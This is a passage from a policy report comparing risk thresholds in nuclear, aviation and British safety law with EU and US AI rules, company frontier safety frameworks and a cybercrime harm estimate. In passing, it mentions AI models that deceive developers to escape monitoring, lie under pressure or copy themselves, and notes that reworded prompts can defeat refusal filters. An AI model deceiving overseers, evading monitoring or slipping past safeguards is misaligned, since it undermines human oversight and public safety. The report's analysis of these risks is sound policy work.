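The taskforce wanted the government to presume that broadly acceptable risks are already ALARP, and to replace the "grossly disproportionate" test with one of what is proportionate. It cited Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge who had called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the law, though lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding. In March 2026 the UK government said it would keep the linear model and the legal dose limits, define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and ask an expert panel to clarify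 which risks are tolerable.

In July, ONR (2026) proposed raising the 0.02 mSv level to 0.1 mSv and renaming it a "regulatory focus level", to make clear that it is not a target for companies. ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings and planned to publish the final version by the end of the year. Under the linear model, 0.1 mSv a year carries a risk of 5 in a million, which is five times the risk that HSE calls broadly acceptable. ONR would in effect stop pressing for improvements once doses fell to 0.1 mSv a year.

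The United States may go further, as President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in May 2025 to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model. Greenwald (2026) argued in *Reconsidering US Radiation Protection Framework Under Executive Order 14300* that any new limits should follow the best available science and a process the public trusts. In July 2026 the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) warned that the wider overhaul of the NRC's rules must not damage confidence in the agency's independence.

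### The American nuclear safety goals

In 1986 the NRC defined acceptable risk from nuclear power by comparing it with risks people already face. For someone living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death, and the plant no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. Americans had about a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of dying in an accident, so the first goal allows a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million.

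The goals guide the NRC's decisions, but a plant does not break the law by missing them. The legal test is "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) says a key question for the NRC's new framework for reactors is how to meet this test.

Applied to AI, the first goal would rule out the assistant but allow the biology model, even though the model could kill 10 million people. If the assistant has 100 million users, each has a 1 in a million chance of being killed by it in a year, which is twice what the goal allows. The biology model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 10 million of the world's 8 billion people, so each person's risk is only 1 in 80 million, well within the goal. This happens because the goal limits each person's risk but not how many people may die at once.

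Nuclear regulators therefore also estimate how often a reactor's core will be damaged and how often a large amount of radioactive material will escape. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a compilation of safety limits posted on a web forum, lists the American benchmarks as 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large release. France's are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million.

### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

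Engineers calculate the frequency of core damage with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a power cut, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

Suppose a reactor loses power from the grid once every 20 years, and each of its two backup generators has a 1 in 50 chance of failing to start. If the failures are independent, both generators fail in 1 of every 2,500 power cuts. Suppose workers then have a 1 in 10 chance of failing to restore power before the core overheats. The yearly chance of core damage by this route is 1/20 × 1/2,500 × 1/10, or 1 in 500,000. Engineers add up the chances for all such routes to estimate the total yearly chance of core damage.

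But one event, such as a flood or a shared maintenance error, could disable both generators. If that happens in only 1 of every 500 power cuts, the yearly chance of core damage rises to about 1 in 83,000, six times the original estimate. This is roughly what happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. An earthquake cut the grid connection. The tsunami that followed was more than twice as high as the plant's owner had prepared for. It flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

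An AI company that relies on several safeguards faces the same problem. Three filters that each miss 1% of dangerous requests will together miss 1 in a million only if their failures are independent, and a trick that gets past one filter may well get past the others.

### How the estimates compare with real accidents

The first major American study of this kind, published in 1975, estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Four years later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had by then run for a combined total of roughly 500 years, so the study's figure implied only about a 2.5% chance of a meltdown. One accident is weak evidence about the rate, but a 1978 review for the NRC had already concluded that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

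The world's power reactors have run for a total of roughly 20,000 years, with three major accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the true rate were one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least three in that time would be about 32%; at one per 100,000, it would be about 0.1%. The record is therefore compatible with the world's reactors having met, on average, the American benchmark for core damage, but not the French one.

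This comparison treats all reactors alike, although Chernobyl's design was unusually dangerous and newer reactors have better safety systems. It also counts Fukushima's three meltdowns as one accident. Even this rough comparison required decades of operating data from hundreds of reactors. A regulator would have far less data on any one generation of AI models.

### One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

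Under American guidance for large airliners, a failure that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people must have a probability below 1 in a billion per flight hour. Officials derived this figure from past accidents. Airliners had once suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. Officials assumed that an aircraft might have 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they divided that rate by 100.

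Manufacturers cannot show by flight tests alone that they meet the ceiling. By the rule of three, they would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night about 340 years. Instead, they test the parts, estimate how often each fails and use fault trees to calculate the whole system's failure rate. Regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. This rule is closer to zero tolerance, and an inspector can check it from the design without relying on any estimate of failure rates.

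Regulators require a more rigorous development process for software whose failure would be more serious. They don't ask for a failure rate for software errors, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate one. AI developers have the same difficulty, and an AI system is harder to inspect than conventional flight software, which engineers can trace line by line to its requirements.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

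Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control.

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The limit for a major failure is 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, 10,000 times looser than the limit for a catastrophic one. The lower rating also meant that Boeing could let MCAS depend on one sensor.

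American accident investigators found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the movement caused by MCAS, but had not simulated the sensor failure that set it off. In the accidents, the bad sensor also triggered several other alarms, which distracted the pilots. Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development, and key officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not know. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

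After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA had estimated a serious risk, but it relied on the warning to keep passengers safe until the software was fixed.

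A company could repeat Boeing's mistake by assuming that a human reviewer will catch an AI system's dangerous outputs. A regulator could ask the company to test reviewers under realistic conditions, including when they are tired or the system is persuasive.

### What different industries tolerate

Safety limits are hard to compare because industries state them in different units. The table converts several limits from *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* into rough yearly figures, assuming an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year and a driver spends 400 hours a year on the road.

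| Failure | Stated limit | Rough yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| One type of catastrophic failure in an airliner | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | 1 in 330,000 per aircraft |
| Failure of all of a car's brakes from random hardware faults | 1 in 100 million per hour | 1 in 250,000 per car |
| Structural failure of an ordinary European building | 1 in 780,000 per year | 1 in 780,000 per building |
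| Core damage in an American reactor | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 per reactor |

Aviation's limit, which looks by far the strictest, applies to each type of failure separately. An airliner with 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, would have a 1 in 3,300 chance of disaster every year. That is three times the American benchmark for core damage, although a meltdown can affect many more people.

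The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looked for limits on much larger disasters. Its *Responsible Scaling* reports that the maximum tolerable frequency for events that kill 1,000 or more people ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. Regulators generally consider levels about 100 times lower broadly acceptable. IAPS tentatively recommended that the AI company Anthropic base its safety thresholds on these ranges, and thought the company's thresholds at the time probably allowed more risk.

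A millionfold range gives a regulator little guidance. Part of the spread comes from disagreement over how much worse one large accident is than many small ones. If HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people were scaled down in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for accidents that kill 1,000 would be 1 in 100,000 a year. The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times rarer, and the limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in a billion a year.

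EU rules already expect developers of the most capable AI models to judge whether their risks are acceptable, so it matters which precedent they choose. For an event that kills 10 million people, extrapolating the Dutch guideline gives a limit of 1 in 100 quadrillion a year. The owner of the biology model would have to make it a trillion times safer to meet that limit, but only 10,000 times safer to meet the British one. Nobody could use a fault tree or test to confirm that the model had met either limit.

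## What AI laws and company policies require

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States set no numerical limit on expected harm. Some provisions ban particular uses of AI outright, while others require developers to keep risk "acceptable" or to publish a safety plan and follow it. An authority therefore has to prove very different things depending on the provision.

| Text | Standard | What triggers the duty | Who judges the risk | What an authority has to prove |
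|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Ban on listed practices | Selling or using AI for a listed practice | Lawmakers, in advance | That the practice occurred and, for some bans, that it was harmful or lacked safeguards |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | "Acceptable" residual risk | A listed high-risk use, such as hiring | Usually the developer | That the developer managed the risk inadequately |
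| EU code of practice | The developer's own criteria for acceptable risk | Training a very large general-purpose model | The developer, subject to review by the EU's AI Office | That the criteria were inadequate or the developer ignored them |
| Laws of California, New York and Illinois | The developer's own published framework | Training a very large model and, for most duties, high revenue | The developer | That the developer broke its framework, failed to report or misled the public |
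| Anthropic's draft federal bill | No imminent catastrophe | An outside evaluator's warning | A federal judge | That a catastrophe is imminent and nothing else would prevent it |

### Bans in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a short list of practices. For example, an employer may not use AI to read workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. To prove a breach, an inspector only has to find the system and show what the employer uses it for. Some of the other bans depend on harm. The Act bans manipulative AI only if it distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so the authority has to prove much more. The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

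In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and on those that generate realistic sexual images of an identifiable person who has not consented. The European Commission had not proposed either ban. National governments and the European Parliament added them during negotiations, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The bans took effect on 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

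The new bans are strictest for people who intend to produce such images. Nobody may sell an app for that purpose or use any AI system to make them. But the developer of an ordinary image generator breaks the law only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the generator lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, but the preamble does not specify how large a reduction is sufficient.

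If users ask an image generator for a million illegal images a day and its filters stop 99.9% of them, each of the 1,000 that get through would be a violation under zero tolerance. Under the EU's rule, the developer may be acting lawfully if nobody has better filters. But the developer also has to correct misuse that it observes or that others report, so it would probably break the law if it learned of a trick that defeated the filters and did nothing.

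*Listeria* rules can give a company a reason not to look for contamination. The regulation avoids creating a similar reason not to test AI filters. Testers have to try to produce illegal images to find out whether the filters work. According to the preamble, the ban on child abuse material should not prevent such testing where national law allows it.

### The campaign for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international bans, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people backed it, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers. The campaign left the exact list of bans to governments, but its examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human approval.

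These two bans would need very different inspections. A ban on AI in nuclear command concerns how a government uses the technology, and other countries could verify it only by inspecting some of the most secret systems that government has. A ban on self-copying concerns what a system can do, so testers could look for the ability before release. But the agreement would have to specify the test and whether a system that copied itself once in a laboratory had violated the ban.

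### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

Article 9 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Their developers must reduce risks until the residual risk is "acceptable". The Act doesn't define "acceptable", and its drafters disagreed about how much effort to demand.

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traced the phrase to European rules on medical devices, which the Commission had interpreted very strictly. An international standard for those devices had let manufacturers weigh costs, much as ALARP does. The Commission objected in 2010, and the standards body later clarified that manufacturers in Europe could not take economic considerations into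 account.

This confused the organisations that certify medical devices, which said they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told their clients to keep cost calculations in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept "state-of-the-art" precautions as evidence that a manufacturer had done everything possible, although the term seems to mean little more than current good practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that the strict wording encouraged companies to hide the trade-offs they were making anyway.

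National governments and the Parliament tried to soften the draft. The governments wanted to limit the duty to risks that developers could "reasonably" reduce through design or by giving users technical information. The Parliament wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, and replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible". It also wanted developers to weigh safeguards against the system's benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the Parliament's version because it would make companies justify their trade-offs openly. They also wanted regulators and the people affected to help decide what is acceptable, since the decision depends on values as well as engineering.

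The final text keeps the limit on which risks count from the governments' draft and "technically feasible" from the Parliament's, but omits "reasonably judged". It mentions an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures but does not specify whether a company may refuse a safeguard because of its cost.

If the law classed the AI assistant as high-risk, a literal reader could argue that its owner must install even the maximal filter, which costs $500 million per death prevented, because it is technically feasible. A reader who gave more weight to "reasonably" and "balance" would reach a result closer to ALARP, which does not require that filter.

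Article 9 comes closest to a risk target in its rules on testing. Developers must test a system against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The developer of a hiring tool might decide, for instance, that the tool may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants. But the Act leaves the number to the developer, who in most cases also certifies that the system complies.

These rules are not yet in force, so no authority has had to decide what "acceptable" means. The EU postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. Those standards will probably determine much of what counts as acceptable, since a company that follows the official ones is presumed to comply.

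### The code for general-purpose models

Separate EU rules for the large general-purpose models behind chatbots have applied since August 2025. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, and can show compliance by following a code of practice.

The code requires developers to consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. For each one, a developer must define levels of risk in advance, based mainly on what the model can do, and explain when it would consider the risk acceptable, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer may not proceed until it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, for example by restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

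This goes further than a duty to publish information, because it bars developers from releasing models they judge too dangerous. But the code does not require numerical estimates of risk, though it allows them. It also sets no common limit on risk, so one company might accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe and another only 1 in a million. The AI Office can challenge a company's criteria, but it would have to argue from general principles about what is adequate, much as a British inspector does when a new technology has no established good practice.

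### More than 50 deaths or $1 billion

Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risks from AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027, although the main duties in the Illinois law don't apply until 2028. The laws are so similar that they amount to a national standard in practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

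All three use nearly the same definition of a catastrophe. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control.

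These figures determine which disasters a developer has to plan for. Smaller harms can still be unlawful, and a family could sue over a single death. The AI assistant's 100 deaths a year fall outside the definition because they happen one at a time and involve no weapon, crime or loss of control. The biology model could kill 10 million people at once, which is easily enough to meet the definition's size requirement. But the law sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk, and a developer might argue that 1 in 100,000 a year is too low.

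The Illinois law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This is a marginal-risk standard, but its baseline leaves out AI models, so competitors' releases cannot raise it. For example, a developer can point out that a dangerous fact appears in a textbook, but cannot rely on a rival's chatbot revealing the same fact.

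None of the three laws prohibits developers from releasing models that are too risky, but earlier bills would have. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025 but dropped it in amendments agreed with the governor.

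Some AI laws require large developers to keep their own safety promises. In Illinois, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have to publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies and how it decides whether to release a model. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

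Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". This should make it easier to catch a company that doesn't follow its own framework. But if the framework is weak and the company follows it, the auditor would have to report that the company complied.

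Developers also have to report serious incidents. The deadline in Illinois is 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The authorities will therefore hear about fewer near misses, and Weil's proposal for punitive damages relies on near misses. Illinois does require a report, even if nobody is hurt, when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it is exempt.

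The state fines are small. California's lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois will charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only its attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). By contrast, a company with $50 billion in yearly sales could face a fine of up to $3.5 billion for breaking Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. A $1 million fine would not deter such a company from skipping a promised test if it expected to earn $50 million by doing so, although bad publicity might.

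A law of this kind also gives companies a reason to promise little. A pledge in a company's framework to halt work when the chance of a catastrophe exceeds 1 in 100,000 gives a prosecutor something definite to prove, while a promise to take "appropriate" measures is much harder to break.

Supporters see these laws as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. Acting too early could lock in rules that don't work, while waiting could leave the public exposed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues for starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments are stronger for risks that give warning before they cause a disaster.

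### What company frameworks promise

Since the states enforce the companies' own frameworks, the public's protection depends on what those frameworks contain. Most use capability thresholds. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a process in which the developer first tests whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

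A typical threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious catastrophic potential. Testers can gather evidence on whether a model meets this threshold, but deciding whether the safeguards are good enough still requires a judgment about risk.

Companies also disagree about what counts as extreme harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under the state laws but fall below OpenAI's threshold.

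The Frontier Model Forum describes an unresolved dispute over whether a company should compare its model's risk with a fixed baseline from the past or with the risk that other companies' models already create. A fixed baseline may put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals ignore it. A moving baseline allows what the forum calls "risk creep". If each new model may add up to 10% to the existing risk, ten releases could raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level even though every company obeyed the limit.

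Elon Musk's company xAI, unusually, set numerical limits. Under its August 2025 framework, it could deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether AI systems lie under pressure. An outsider with the right questions could check these limits more easily than a standard like "acceptable". But they limit failures in a test, not the probability or size of a disaster. If each rewording of a forbidden question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, someone who tried 14 versions would have about an even chance of getting an answer.

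In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere lowest with 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The researchers think companies should express this limit as a probability and a severity. A company could have scored 54% by adopting the best practice of its peers on every criterion.

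The scores measure written commitments, not how safely a company behaves, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. Their benchmark also favours explicit risk targets, so companies that rely on capability thresholds because they distrust numerical estimates score lower. The most important finding for enforcement, which doesn't depend on that preference, is that many commitments were too vague for the researchers to tell what would break them. They also note that what counts as a violation under California's law is legally unclear.

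### Anthropic's retreat from an absolute limit

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy a potentially catastrophic model unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". This implied the company would stop if it could not make a model safe enough, whatever its competitors did. The new policy drops that commitment. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, but promises to adopt only some of them on its own.

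Anthropic's main argument is that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. Suppose two companies each create a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe. If one stops, the total risk roughly halves. But if the other takes over its customers and cuts corners, raising its own risk to 3 in 1,000, the pause has made the public less safe. Anthropic considers an outcome like this likely enough to prepare for, though it says the situation has not yet arisen. The argument is coherent, but it depends on a prediction about competitors that is hard to test and that suits Anthropic's interests.

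Anthropic had another reason for changing its policy, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to do so.

Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a promise to report publicly every three to six months on the risk that remains after its safeguards, and to explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve it. Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead over its rivals, or if all the rivals with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe. Otherwise, it may release a model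 even if it considers the industry's overall risk high. The FDA similarly weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects, but Anthropic makes the decision about its own product.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that stopped work would give governments a convincing warning, but one that reported a high risk and defended releasing the model would attract less attention. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

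Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the change more favourably. The old commitment was never as firm as many people believed. Its first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second let it do so if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and they think it is better to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard.

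The episode also shows a weakness in laws that enforce a company's own framework, since the company can rewrite it. Anthropic keeps separate documents to meet its legal duties, so the February change did not automatically alter those documents. But the state laws set no minimum level of safety that would stop a developer from weakening them too.

### When the government could block a model

If competition prevents companies from limiting risk on their own, the natural remedy is a law that binds them all. The United States has no such federal law. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), President Trump has announced a voluntary agreement that relies largely on companies policing themselves, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligent AI, with 20-year prison sentences for developers who violate the ban.

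In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal legislation that would require safety tests, public risk reports and independent evaluation. Under one of its options for blocking dangerous models, an agency could act if a developer failed to publish the reports, used an unqualified or biased evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. These violations are easy to prove because the agency doesn't have to estimate risk. The agency could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards. The framework does not define what probability is significant.

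Anthropic suggested several ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to ask a court to impose penalties or barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The second restriction would make the evaluator's opinion decisive, so companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator. To prevent this, the framework would have officials rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers.

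A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress leaked in October. Under the draft, an evaluator who found a catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington. The judge would decide whether to stop the release, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. The definition of catastrophe again required more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

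Critics objected most strongly to the conditions for acting. Officials would have to show the threat was "imminent" and that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this an "absurdly high bar" and argued that the bill would be worse than no law. The draft would also prevent states from enforcing stricter safety laws. In June, Anthropic had said Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's own framework.

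Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the thresholds came directly from California law. He added that the bill would not protect companies from liability or stop the government from using its other powers, and he accepted that it might be time to reconsider the thresholds. His reply does not answer the objection about imminence. California uses the 50-death figure to decide which risks a developer must address in its framework, whereas the draft uses it to limit when the government can step in. A judge would probably not call the biology model's 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of disaster imminent, so the government could not block the model.

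## Estimates of expected harm from AI misuse and catastrophe

A law that capped the biology model's risk at 1 in a million a year would be useless unless someone could estimate that risk. Most current AI laws and company policies avoid this problem by setting no numerical limit. Researchers have begun to estimate these risks, and have made much more progress on cybercrime than on biological weapons or loss of control.

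### The case for limiting risk directly

Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk target has several advantages over a capability threshold. It limits harm directly, whereas a capability threshold can restrict a harmless model. It lets a regulator hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard, such as a maximum number of expected deaths. A company that commits to a limit in advance has to act on its risk estimates, and can't decide afterwards that the risk it found is acceptable. The company can still develop cheaper or better safeguards.

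Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. As Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, a regulator could treat different risks consistently by estimating them, without setting a limit. A company that can't change the limit also has a stronger reason to lower the risk estimate.

A major objection to risk targets is that estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on terrorists and on weak points in infrastructure, so neither has all the information it needs. Makers of general-purpose AI, like suppliers of electricity, cannot foresee or answer for every use, so a rule has to specify which harms count. Officials must also decide how much a life is worth and how cautious to be about uncertain dangers, though companies already make those decisions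 implicitly whenever they release a model.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk targets mainly to set capability thresholds. For example, a government might accept at most 100 expected deaths a year from AI-assisted attacks. Analysts would model how an AI system could contribute to attacks, estimate how capable it would have to be for expected deaths to exceed 100, and set the capability threshold there. Testers would then only have to measure the system's capabilities. Because the estimate might be badly wrong, it would be one consideration among several. A company that exceeded the target might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests, instead of stopping automatically.

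A regulator would still have to check the estimates and might need to produce its own. To make manipulation harder, it could require companies to have different people estimate different stages of an attack, so that no single person controls the total.

Later work has developed the method further but has not overturned this advice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) also treats capability thresholds as a compromise until risk estimates improve. By 2026, researchers had developed a six-step method for estimating risk and applied it to nine cyberattack scenarios. Companies have been slower to change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that company thresholds still mainly reflect whether harm is possible rather than how likely it is, and often include no safety margin.

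### A worked estimate for cybercrime

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) estimates how much harm from cybercrime would increase if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. For each type of attack, it calculates the expected yearly harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. It then subtracts the harm that would occur without AI, adds up the differences, and multiplies the total by a factor for how openly the company releases the model.

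For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. Half succeed, at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that AI adds 5,000 attempts and that 60% of these succeed, which adds $12 billion. Phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords, costs only about $10,000 per success. But Anterola and colleagues assume that AI adds 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed, which adds $19.2 billion. Altogether, ten types of attack add $67.9 billion a year.

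The total without AI, $500 billion a year, comes from a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with figures for security spending. Their 90% interval was $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many never report a crime.

Anterola and colleagues compare the added harm with $1 billion, the damage figure in the state AI laws. To stay below that figure, a company would have to reduce the added harm to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9). The company would have to reduce the added harm to about 7% of that level if the true baseline is $100 billion, or to 0.7% if the baseline is $1 trillion.

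| How the company releases the model | Added harm per year if the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Lets the public use it on the company's servers | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Does the same with stronger safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
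| Admits only vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Keeps it inside the company | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

### What the $68 billion rests on

As Anterola and colleagues say, nearly all the inputs except the baseline total are assumptions. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion. The 60% success rate comes from a test in which Mythos completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. When they instead multiplied estimates for each stage of a similar attack, they got 8.4%. Using that rate would cut the contribution of attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

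The table's most important assumption is that vetting customers removes more than 99% of the added harm. Nobody has measured how many criminals would get through the identity checks, borrow someone else's account or steal the model, so vetted access might meet the 1.5% target or miss it by a wide margin.

Some errors probably make the estimate too high, such as the assumption that AI does nothing to help defenders, who can use it to block scams and repair software. If defenders cancelled out all the added harm from low-skill crime, the total would fall to about $18 billion. Other errors could make the estimate too low. The calculation applies the 60% success rate only to the 5,000 extra attacks on large companies. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from 50% to 60%, this type of attack would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

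The estimate is also only loosely comparable to the legal threshold, because the state laws count $1 billion of damage from a single incident, while the estimate adds up a whole year of crime. Nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from scams, phishing and other low-skill crime in which no single attack causes close to $1 billion of damage. A yearly ceiling of $1 billion would therefore restrict systems that could never cause a catastrophe as the laws define it.

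Under these assumptions, even a model that failed every run of the network test would add about $50 billion a year in expected harm. Almost all of that comes from the low-skill crimes, which the test doesn't measure.

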